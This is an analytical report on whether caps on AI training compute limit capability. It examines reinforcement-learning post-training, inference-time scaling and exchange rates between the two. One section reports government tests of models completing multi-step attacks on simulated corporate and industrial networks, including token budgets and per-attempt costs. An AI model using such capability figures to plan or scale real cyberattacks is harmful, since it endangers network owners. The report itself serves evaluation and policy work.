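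Boizard and colleagues are inconsistent about the larger students. They report in one passage that no reasoning model matched an instruction-tuned model of equal training compute, but in another that reasoning models from 7 billion parameters upwards are among the most efficient on open-ended tasks. Both accounts have the disadvantage of reasoning shrinking as models grow.

This seems to conflict with a compute-equivalent gain of around ten for reasoning training. Most of the conflict arises because Boizard and colleagues count only the compute for fine-tuning the student, not for pretraining the base models. Suppose the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models were each pretrained on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that takes 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP for the smaller model and 4.2 × 10^23 for the larger. Fine-tuning the smaller one on 1.3 million reasoning examples, at an assumed 5,000 tokens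 each, adds about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of its pretraining compute. Saving four-fifths of that is trivial compared with the extra 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP needed to pretrain the larger model. Under a cap on total training compute, the small reasoning model therefore uses much less of the allowance than the larger model.

The same scores also give a rough estimate of the compute-equivalent gain. If all the students had equal amounts of pretraining data, their pretraining compute is proportional to their size. On open-ended maths, the 3-billion-parameter reasoning model beat a model almost five times larger, so the gain is at least 4.7. On general multiple-choice questions, it scored between the 3- and 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned models, so the gain is between 1 and 2.3. These figures are mostly below ten, perhaps partly because the instruction-tuned students had also learned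 from a much stronger teacher, which raised the scores the reasoning models had to beat. Small models also benefit less. The smallest student lost 6 points on general multiple-choice questions when it learned to reason.

Both sides of the comparison leave out the teacher's compute. With 22 billion active parameters, the teacher would need about 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP to write the reasoning examples in the calculation above, more than twice what the 3-billion-parameter student needs to learn from them. That is still small compared with pretraining, but it assumes the teacher already exists. A developer without one has to use reinforcement learning, which works less well on small models. Boizard and colleagues cite a test by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which a distilled model averaged 71.55 across several benchmarks and a counterpart trained only by reinforcement learning averaged 58.45.

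### How the returns grow and flatten

For reinforcement learning itself, the main study of returns to compute is the one by Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 chip-hours. They held the model and the problems fixed, trained for longer and longer, and tracked the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 problems kept out of training. An S-shaped curve fitted the results:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

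R is the success rate after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For example, a model with a starting success rate of 20%, a ceiling of 60% and a B of 2, about the value Khatri and colleagues found for their own training recipe, would succeed 40% of the time at C_mid. Twice that compute would bring it to 52%, four times to about 58% and ten times to just under 60%, so extra compute past the midpoint soon adds very little.

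Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a training run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000 chip-hours of that run. The ceiling in the formula depends partly on how the model is trained. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer attempts also raised it, although the model then improved more slowly at first. The researchers trained repeatedly on the same set of about 53,000 problems, so some of the flattening may come from a shortage of new problems that the model could solve sometimes but not always.

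Developers report that performance keeps improving for longer when they keep supplying suitable tasks. Microsoft AI (2026) describes log-linear improvement over many thousands of steps for its model MAI-Thinking-1, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. This is compatible with an S-curve, whose middle stretch is nearly straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The coding company Cursor writes in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, its announcement of its own model, that the model began to solve most of its problems during training, so the company kept creating harder ones. It used 25 times more synthetic tasks than for the previous version.

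*Predictable GRPO* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the flattening, treating the plateau as a point where the training process comes to rest. GRPO is a common algorithm that compares each attempt at a problem with other attempts at the same problem. Even if that explanation is right, the resting point is specific to a particular set-up. Interconnects' *How to scale RL*, a commentary on Khatri and colleagues' work, notes that the fitted curves forecast the end of a run from its beginning and are far less general than the scaling laws known for pretraining. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both S-shaped and log-linear curves and found that their reliability varied with the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test. A regulator cannot yet use any published curve to predict how much reinforcement learning would add to an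 arbitrary base model.

### What stronger pretraining contributes

Khatri and colleagues also trained a larger model, with 17 billion active parameters. It had a much higher performance ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. But the two models came from different pretraining runs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

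Shen and colleagues' chess study does. They pretrained models on human games at 10 sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, with 11 compute budgets from 6.5 × 10^16 to 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP. After a round of fine-tuning, they put models of four of these sizes through reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, covering 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. Shen and colleagues summarise the results in this form:

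score = f(pretraining loss) + g(parameters, tokens) × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

Here C is reinforcement-learning compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. A lower pretraining loss raises the score that a model reaches with a given amount of reinforcement learning, and more pretraining tokens increase the gain from each further tenfold increase in C. The rank correlation between loss and score was 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at 10^20, so heavy reinforcement learning did not erase the differences between base models.

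These results also suggest how a developer should divide a fixed amount of training compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Starting reinforcement learning early, from a weakly pretrained model, brought no benefit. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with total compute, from about 20% when the best model had 50 million parameters to about 28% when it had 680 million. These shares come from the fitted formula, which Shen and colleagues applied only up to 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of a 10^24 FLOP cap.

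The pattern also appears outside chess. Shen and colleagues took 14 snapshots of a 1-billion-parameter language model as it trained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then gave each snapshot the same post-training. The later snapshots again scored higher and improved faster. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar test in programming, in which a 30-billion-parameter model received three different amounts of further pretraining on code, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss again earned higher reward. Three data points are thin evidence, but this model is much larger than the chess models.

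### New abilities or better odds

Reinforcement learning may teach a model new ways to solve problems, or it may only make the model more likely to use ones it already has. In the second case, pretraining would determine which problems the model can solve. Researchers test this by giving a base model and its trained version many attempts at each problem. If the base model solves as many problems in 1,024 attempts as the trained version does, training has probably just improved the odds on each attempt.

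Cheng and colleagues trained two models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on 48,000 maths problems. In maths, training usually raised the success rate on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, which suggests that it made some rare but useful approaches even rarer. On a planning task called BoxNet, one model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. The researchers also classified the strategies behind 3,840 answers from one trained model. About 13% used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, though some of those strategies might have appeared in a larger sample.

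Shen and colleagues found that, on easy chess puzzles, training mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. In Cursor's much larger training run for Composer 2, the average score and the best score over several attempts rose together.

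Reinforcement learning can matter for a cap even if it only makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes solve. A base model that solves a task once in a thousand attempts is of little use to anyone who cannot tell which attempt worked, and reinforcement learning can make it succeed on most attempts. Its uneven gains across tasks are a more relevant limit. After identical maths training, the scores of Cheng and colleagues' two models moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside maths.

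### The growing share of training compute

Post-training still used a small share of compute in the first reasoning models. DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute, apparently by comparing chip-hours. Since chips run less efficiently in reinforcement learning, the share measured in FLOP was probably lower, perhaps about 2%.

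OpenAI increased reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. If Epoch AI is right that reasoning training added less than 20% to o3's total training compute, and the two models had similar base models, then reasoning training added less than about 2% to o1's. According to SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly equal pretraining losses, which is consistent with that account, though outsiders disagree about some of these base models.

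GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, yet did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Epoch AI uses round numbers to illustrate how this could happen. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. If new methods cut the pretraining cost tenfold, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would match GPT-4.5's performance. Post-training's share of the total would rise from 1% to 9%.

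OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because larger models take longer to work through practice tasks and the methods first needed many trial runs. The compute used in those trials does not count towards the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run took less.

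Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were able to increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1% of pretraining compute, the old norm, to 100% in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would at least double the whole training budget, so Epoch AI expected in September 2025 that such growth could last little more than another year.

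For some specialised models, post-training has since come to use more compute than pretraining. Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model as Composer 1, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining had. Cursor says additional training and reinforcement learning made up 85% of Composer 2.5's compute. If the other 15% is the original pretraining, the later stages used nearly six times as much. The 85% probably includes further pretraining on code, so the share used for reinforcement learning is unknown.

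Composer 2.5 is another 2026 release that improved without a new base model. Cursor built both it and Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese developer Moonshot. The coding company Cognition likewise built SWE-1.6 from the same pretrained model as SWE-1.5. In Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that the company had scaled its training systems to allow about a hundred times more compute, and that an unfinished version scored 11% higher on a test of software tasks. The model also thinks for longer and takes more turns on hard problems, so some of the improvement comes from higher inference compute. Both companies tested their own products, and better training methods and data contributed alongside compute, but a fixed base model clearly left room for further gains.

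### What this means for a cap on pretraining

Post-training was small enough to leave out of a cap when it used 1% as much compute as pretraining, but it is not at Composer 2.5's proportions. If a cap of 10^24 FLOP covered only pretraining, a developer with the same split could use another 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP for later training, for a total of almost seven times the cap.

Counting pretraining and post-training under one limit would close that route but would not remove the gains from post-training. If a developer under a combined cap of 10^24 FLOP spent 28% on post-training, the share that Shen and colleagues' formula favoured for their larger models, it would still have 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for pretraining. Copying Composer 2.5's split would leave only 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP for pretraining, and the weaker base model would limit the performance of any model built on it.

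A cap on pretraining alone would still limit models' abilities, because reinforcement learning achieves more with a stronger base model. Developers' plans also suggest this. For example, Cursor built two versions of Composer on Kimi K2.5 and is now training a significantly larger model from scratch with ten times more total compute. But nobody has measured how far post-training can take a fixed base model as methods and practice tasks keep improving, so the cap would limit final ability only loosely, and its effect would be hard to predict.

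Composer 2.5 also shows that one developer can pretrain a model and another can improve it. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, and a different company apparently spent several times the original compute on it. A rule that restarted the compute count whenever a model changed hands would miss most of the training that went into such a model.

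## Experiments that vary the inference budget

Other experiments keep a model's weights fixed and vary only how much compute it can use on each task, so any gain comes from inference compute. The main evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models and has run them with budgets of up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

### Ways of spending more on a task

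The simplest way to increase the inference budget is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the text it works from, so it can split a problem into steps, correct mistakes and try another approach. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) varied the limit on how many tokens a model could write and found that accuracy followed an S-shaped curve. Accuracy stayed near zero until the limit approached the length a solution needs, rose sharply around that length, and then levelled off.

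A user can also have the model make many separate attempts and select one, by majority vote, verification or running a test.

In an agent run, the model works with tools over many turns, issuing a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, eventually fills up. In a step called compaction, the software then replaces the earlier turns with a summary that the model writes, so the run can continue. Several agents can also share a task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, central coordination improved performance by 81% on work that divides into parallel parts, but every multi-agent arrangement performed 39–70% worse than a single agent on step-by-step reasoning.

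*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents use about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single reasoning question, largely because the software feeds the same context back to the model at every turn. An agent that takes 100 turns with 100,000 tokens of context per turn processes 10 million tokens, although it may have written only a small fraction of them. Providers can store and reuse the results of processing earlier text, so computation grows more slowly than the token count.

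The example model with 100 billion parameters would use about 2 × 10^19 FLOP on a run of 100 million tokens, even if it processed every token afresh. That is 1/50,000 of its training compute.

### Results on long cyber tasks

AISI built two simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test models on multi-step attacks. The attack on a corporate network has 32 steps, and the attack on an industrial control system has 7. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no observed plateau. The person running the model needed no special technical skill to get this gain.

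Better models made a larger difference than bigger budgets. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the corporate range, while Claude Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later, completed 9.8. If Opus 4.6 gained the full 59% from a tenfold increase in tokens, its average would rise to about 15.6 steps. The best single run completed 22 steps. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

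Some results appear only above a certain budget. No model that AISI tested completed the corporate range with a budget below 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million tokens, a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Neither range had active defences, so these results do not show how the models would perform against a defended network.

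AISI also has a suite of shorter cyber tasks, which it used in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

### What the next ten points cost

On that suite, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. This is a log-linear relationship, a straight line on a logarithmic scale of tokens:

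score = a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here b is the number of points that each doubling of the tokens adds, and a sets the starting level. Gaining ten points requires multiplying the tokens by 2^(10/b).

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, and the success rate rises by 25 percentage points, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, every ten additional points take about 1.9 doublings, or 3.6 times as many tokens, so reaching 40% requires about 180 million tokens and reaching 50% about 660 million. Going from 5% to 15% takes about 5 million extra tokens, while going from 30% to 40% takes about 130 million.

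At the price of AISI's most expensive run, an attempt would cost up to about $220 at the 40% level and $790 at the 50% level. These costs are high for a laboratory that must repeat hundreds of tasks several times, but low for someone who needs a single success. The number of tokens needed, and therefore the cost, also depends strongly on how many points each doubling of tokens adds. Ten more points would take 32 times as many tokens if each doubling added 2 points, and about 1,000 times as many if it added 1.

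The straight line is an average over tasks that individually behave quite differently. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues approximate each task's success rate with its own S-shaped curve. If the budgets at which these curves rise are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget makes roughly the same number of additional tasks solvable, and the average rises steadily. The line therefore depends on both the tasks chosen and the model. It flattens when the model can't solve the remaining tasks at any budget, or when no tasks remain.

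This view also explains why one long run differs from many short ones. If independent attempts at a task each have a 10% chance of success, it takes 22 of them to raise the chance of at least one success to 90%, so the curve for that task rises slowly. Jorgensen and colleagues found that the number of tokens a long run needs to solve a given task varies much less than the number needed with repeated independent attempts, so success can go from rare to common over a narrower range of budgets.

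### Longer tasks need more tokens

The budget a task requires grows with the time a skilled person would need for it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compares the two for 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. For each task it takes the fewest tokens that any tested agent needed. The points roughly follow a power law, in which one quantity is proportional to the other raised to a fixed exponent:

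tokens = k × (human time)^p

AISI reports a fitted exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. It also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for week-long work. Tokens grow faster than human time in these figures, so they fit better if human time scales as tokens raised to the reported exponent. In that case p is between 1 and about 1.4, and a task twice as long takes 2 to 2.7 times as many tokens.

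AISI's measurements of time horizons support the same conclusion. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the budget on its cyber suite from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one model's horizon grew from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and that of the most capable models grew from about 2 hours to 14. This 20-fold increase in budget lengthened horizons six- or sevenfold, slightly less than the eightfold increase that an exponent of 0.7 predicts. The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the others because, as of May 2026, the longest task in the suite took an expert only 12 hours.

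The power law gives only a rough estimate of how many tokens a task needs, because the scatter around it is wide and it leaves out tasks that no agent solved. Newer models can also need far fewer tokens than it predicts. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six cyber tasks longer than eight hours, with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens.

Spending on tokens can also rise for two reasons, according to Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026). A model may be taking on longer tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. Only the second is inference scaling, and experiments that vary the budget on a fixed set of tasks measure it. The power law mainly describes the first.

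### Six models on five benchmarks

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested whether the results on cyber tasks hold elsewhere (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). They used three generations of models each from Anthropic and OpenAI. They gave all six models the same simple scaffold, with compaction and up to 999 submissions per run, and ran each task ten times. The table shows the average gain when they raised the budget from the top of the range evaluators typically use. The last column converts the gain to points per tenfold increase in tokens.

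| Benchmark | Budget in tokens | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
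| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that models have little left to gain on the two software benchmarks beyond typical budgets. This is convincing for SWE-Bench Pro, but less so for TerminalBench, where the budget rose by only about a third and all six models were still improving at the limit. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test had only twelve problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

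Software tasks show a much larger gain when the starting budget is lower. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. This is compatible with the table, which starts at 7.3 and 16 million tokens, after most of that improvement has happened.

On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may lack the necessary medical knowledge, that the automatic grader may fail to reward better answers, or that the scaffold may be poorly suited to the test.

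### Why feedback from the task matters

Extra attempts help more when the model can find out whether the last one worked. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by varying the reply to a submitted answer. In half the runs, the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer, and in the other half it reported whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, gave its score.

The difference was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools. Resubmitting added 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when they did not. The questions were not multiple choice, so the models could not go through a list of options. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success. The models could run code on both and probably learned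 much of what they needed to know that way, although they could also run code on SWE-Bench Pro.

Even the runs without feedback overstate how useful extra attempts would be in practice, because the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct. When they scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept their correct answers.

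Splitting a fixed budget into ten shorter runs increased the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks. These figures assume that somebody can recognise the one good answer among ten. The HealthBench gain is probably also too high because a language model graded the answers, with large random errors in both directions. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, but picking the best of ten scores favours answers that the grader happened to overrate.

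AISI likewise finds the largest gains where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in programming, cybersecurity and maths. It expects smaller gains where feedback is missing, delayed or unreliable. The benefits of inference scaling are therefore concentrated in a few fields, but these include cybersecurity, which is one of the main reasons governments worry about capable models.

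### Newer models make better use of large budgets

Until late 2025, models' scores on cyber tests usually levelled off soon as the inference budget grew, because the models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from errors. AISI and Irregular found that models released from November 2025 onwards could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allowed.

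For models released over roughly the year to July 2026, AISI found that the growth trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A test with a small fixed budget therefore understates both what the best models can do and how quickly they are improving.

The tendency of newer models to gain more from extra tokens is weaker outside cybersecurity. McFadyen and colleagues measured the correlation between a model's release date and the points it gained from each tenfold increase in tokens, where 1 means that every newer model gained more than every older one and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.94 for AISI's shorter cyber tasks, 0.6 for both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.2 for SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Each benchmark outside cybersecurity had results for only six models,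 so even the 0.6 is only suggestive.

Newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently. They solved a larger share of tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and were more reliable on five, but used fewer tokens per solution on only four. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks, depending on the suite.

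Part of the change may come from how models handle runs longer than any in their training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that improve only up to the largest amount of compute they used per task during training from models that keep improving beyond it. Tillman thinks the ability to keep improving is recent and expects it to grow as developers get better at managing context and coordinating several agents. If so, a model trained before a cap could gain more from a large inference budget later than it does now, because better scaffolding doesn't require new training.

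### When a fresh start is better

Very long runs eventually become a poor use of tokens, even for capable agents on tasks where every submission is scored. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial agents on 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster, with up to 100 million tokens per session. It compared the best solution found at each budget using Elo, the chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means expected odds of 10 to 1.

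Independent attempts provide a natural benchmark on this scale. If one person draws ten attempts and another draws one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best. The odds are therefore 10 to 1 that the best is among the ten, so making ten times as many independent attempts always adds 400 points. The agents often beat that rate at first, because they learned from their earlier work on the problem. In the pooled results, however, all four were improving more slowly than independent attempts would by the time they reached the largest budgets.

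A few parallel sessions often worked better than one long session or many short ones. On one packing puzzle with a total budget of 100 million tokens, three parallel sessions beat a single long one by 264 points, enough to win about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short ones by 355 points. The strongest human contestants, though, kept improving for days and overtook the agents. METR (2026) likewise expects agents' returns to spending to flatten sooner than people's on most current tasks.

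### From tokens to training compute

Because the weights were fixed, the extra ability must have come from inference, which a training-compute cap does not limit. McFadyen and colleagues regard their gains as a lower bound, because they used one simple scaffold and did not tailor it to each benchmark.

The same design cannot show how much extra training compute would produce the same gain, because that requires comparing models trained with different, known amounts of compute. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tries to estimate this equivalence and finds that performance plateaus, whereas AISI did not find a plateau in its cyber scenarios.

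Published scores often lack the information needed for a conversion. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 reports of results on the benchmarks they used, and 42 did not state a token budget. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes that evaluators replace single scores with curves of performance against compute.

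## How far inference can replace training compute

Researchers express the gains from inference in units of training compute by comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, each run at several inference budgets.

### Curves of equal performance

On a chart with training compute along the bottom and inference compute per task up the side, both on logarithmic scales, a curve of equal performance joins all the points that give the same score. For example, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might get 70% of a set of questions right using 1,000 tokens on each, while a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might need 15,000 tokens on each to do as well. Both points would lie on the 70% curve, which slopes down to the right.

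The slope holds only over a limited range, which gives the curve its L shape. On the left, the curve becomes vertical because below some amount of training compute, a model cannot reach the score however long it works. A model that never learned the chemistry behind a question, for example, won't learn it by thinking for longer. On the right, the curve flattens because every answer requires some minimum amount of inference, and some tasks take any model several steps. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, derive a case where step-by-step reasoning succeeds on tasks where making models larger had stopped improving their direct answers. Epoch AI notes that between the two ends of the curve, the trade-off often works over a few orders of magnitude.

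A cap is a vertical line on this chart. Developers must stay to the left of it but can move up by using as much inference compute as they can pay for, so the cap rules out only the performance levels whose curves become vertical to the right of the line. How much protection the cap gives depends on the exchange rate (how much inference compute replaces a tenfold cut in training compute) and the span (how many such cuts are possible before the curve becomes vertical).

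Replacing training compute with inference compute greatly increases total compute for a company with many users. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows that if a tenfold cut in training compute can be offset by a tenfold increase in inference compute, a developer minimises the total by using equal amounts for training and for running the model for all its users. If a developer would otherwise use 10^25 FLOP for each, a training cap of 10^24 FLOP means that the same performance for the same users takes 10^26 FLOP of inference, and the total rises fivefold. Someone with only a handful of tasks needs almost no extra compute, because their inference is tiny compared with the training run.

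### Early estimates

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) first measured the rate at which inference compute can substitute for training compute. Jones used AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself, to train about 200 networks to play the board game Hex. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a search through a tree of possible continuations, so a larger tree takes more inference compute. Jones varied the tree from 1 to 512 positions. On a 9-by-9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let the program play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search, until the tree had shrunk to a single position.

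Jones was surprised that search could so easily replace training, and suggested that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. The experiment covered a short range of search, from 1 position to 512. That is 2.7 orders of magnitude, which at Jones's rate replaces at most 2.3 orders of magnitude of training compute. Search also cannot improve on perfect play.

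In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI extended the idea to language models. Epoch AI reproduces their estimates of how far each technique can shift compute between training and inference, in orders of magnitude:

| Technique | Span in training compute | Span in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the balance between model size and training data | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Tree search in games | 1.6 | 1.6 |
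| Pruning (removing weights the model hardly needs) | About 1 | About 1 |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 3 | 6 |

Their rule of thumb was that one technique can save about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute in exchange for using somewhat more than one extra order of magnitude of the other. They expected a combination of techniques to save two to three orders of magnitude, but saw little to gain from combining more than two techniques. Where a computer can easily check answers and wrong answers do no harm, a developer could increase inference compute by six orders of magnitude to save three orders of magnitude of training compute. They thought few economically important tasks met these conditions, but named hacking and chip design as possible examples.

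The table has no figure for chain of thought, the technique behind today's reasoning models, because Villalobos and Atkinson could not work out its span. The tradeoff in the first row, between model size and training data, has become more important since 2023. A developer can reach a given score with a smaller model by training it on more data than is most efficient, which takes extra training compute but reduces the compute needed for each answer. Ruiloba Portilla finds that developers do this more each year, with models shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the most efficient size for their training compute. Under a cap, they could instead train larger models on less data. By the 2023 estimate, that could reduce training compute by up to 1.2 orders of magnitude while increasing inference compute by only 0.7, and it should help on every kind of task.

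### Ord's argument about thresholds

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford turned these exchange rates into an argument about regulation in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If extra inference at deployment makes a model more capable, a model trained below a legal threshold can perform like one trained above it. Ord offers this rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of extra inference

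In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference performs like one trained with about 10^27 FLOP, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The coefficient of 0.7 is a midpoint from the research Ord cites, which suggests that ten times more inference is equivalent to between 0.5 and 1 orders of magnitude more pretraining. That range would put the model between 10^26 and 10^28. At Villalobos and Atkinson's rate for easily checked answers, four orders of magnitude more inference replaces only two of training, so the model reaches 10^26.

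Using 10,000 times as much inference compute is affordable for a single task. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens, so the larger amount is 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or 10 million tokens. Evaluators already give agents budgets of that size. But the same chips could serve only one ten-thousandth as many tasks, and Ord expects people to use very large multiples on a small number of important tasks at first.

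Ord's main reservation is that many techniques reach a plateau that more inference cannot lift, and that getting past one takes substantial research. Most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute might be wasted on a model at GPT-4's level. On the other hand, Ord points out that OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the two are different models, and some of o3's higher score came from better training.

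The first version described inference scaling as "breaking" governance by compute thresholds. Eight months later, the revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), said that it complicates them. The revision keeps the 10^24 example but argues that thresholds may still be worth having, because heavily trained models benefit from inference too and will probably remain the most capable. This is a good defence of a threshold that picks out the strongest models for scrutiny, which only has to rank them correctly. It is a weaker defence of a cap, which is meant to keep every model below some absolute level of ability. The cap would fail if inference lifted models above that level, even if their ranking stayed the same.

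### A comparison across current models

Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument against public data, in a project for a MIRI fellowship that does not represent MIRI's views. The scores and token counts come from Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, and the training compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates. The four benchmarks are GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, the 2025 AIME maths competition and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

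The averages rose with token use and then levelled off or fell. Ruiloba Portilla next split the results by training compute, and the models with more of it scored higher at every token budget. Training compute therefore still matters, but this result does not rule out replacing it with inference. Even where inference can replace training compute, a model with less training needs more tokens for the same score, which is why equal-performance curves slope downwards.

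The exchange rate comes from comparing how many tokens each group needed to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, though Ruiloba Portilla reports 1.4 orders, which would be a factor of 25. The corrected figure is very close to Jones's 15 for Hex, but this is probably a coincidence because the systems are so different. On the long-document test, a similar reduction in training compute required about ten times more tokens.

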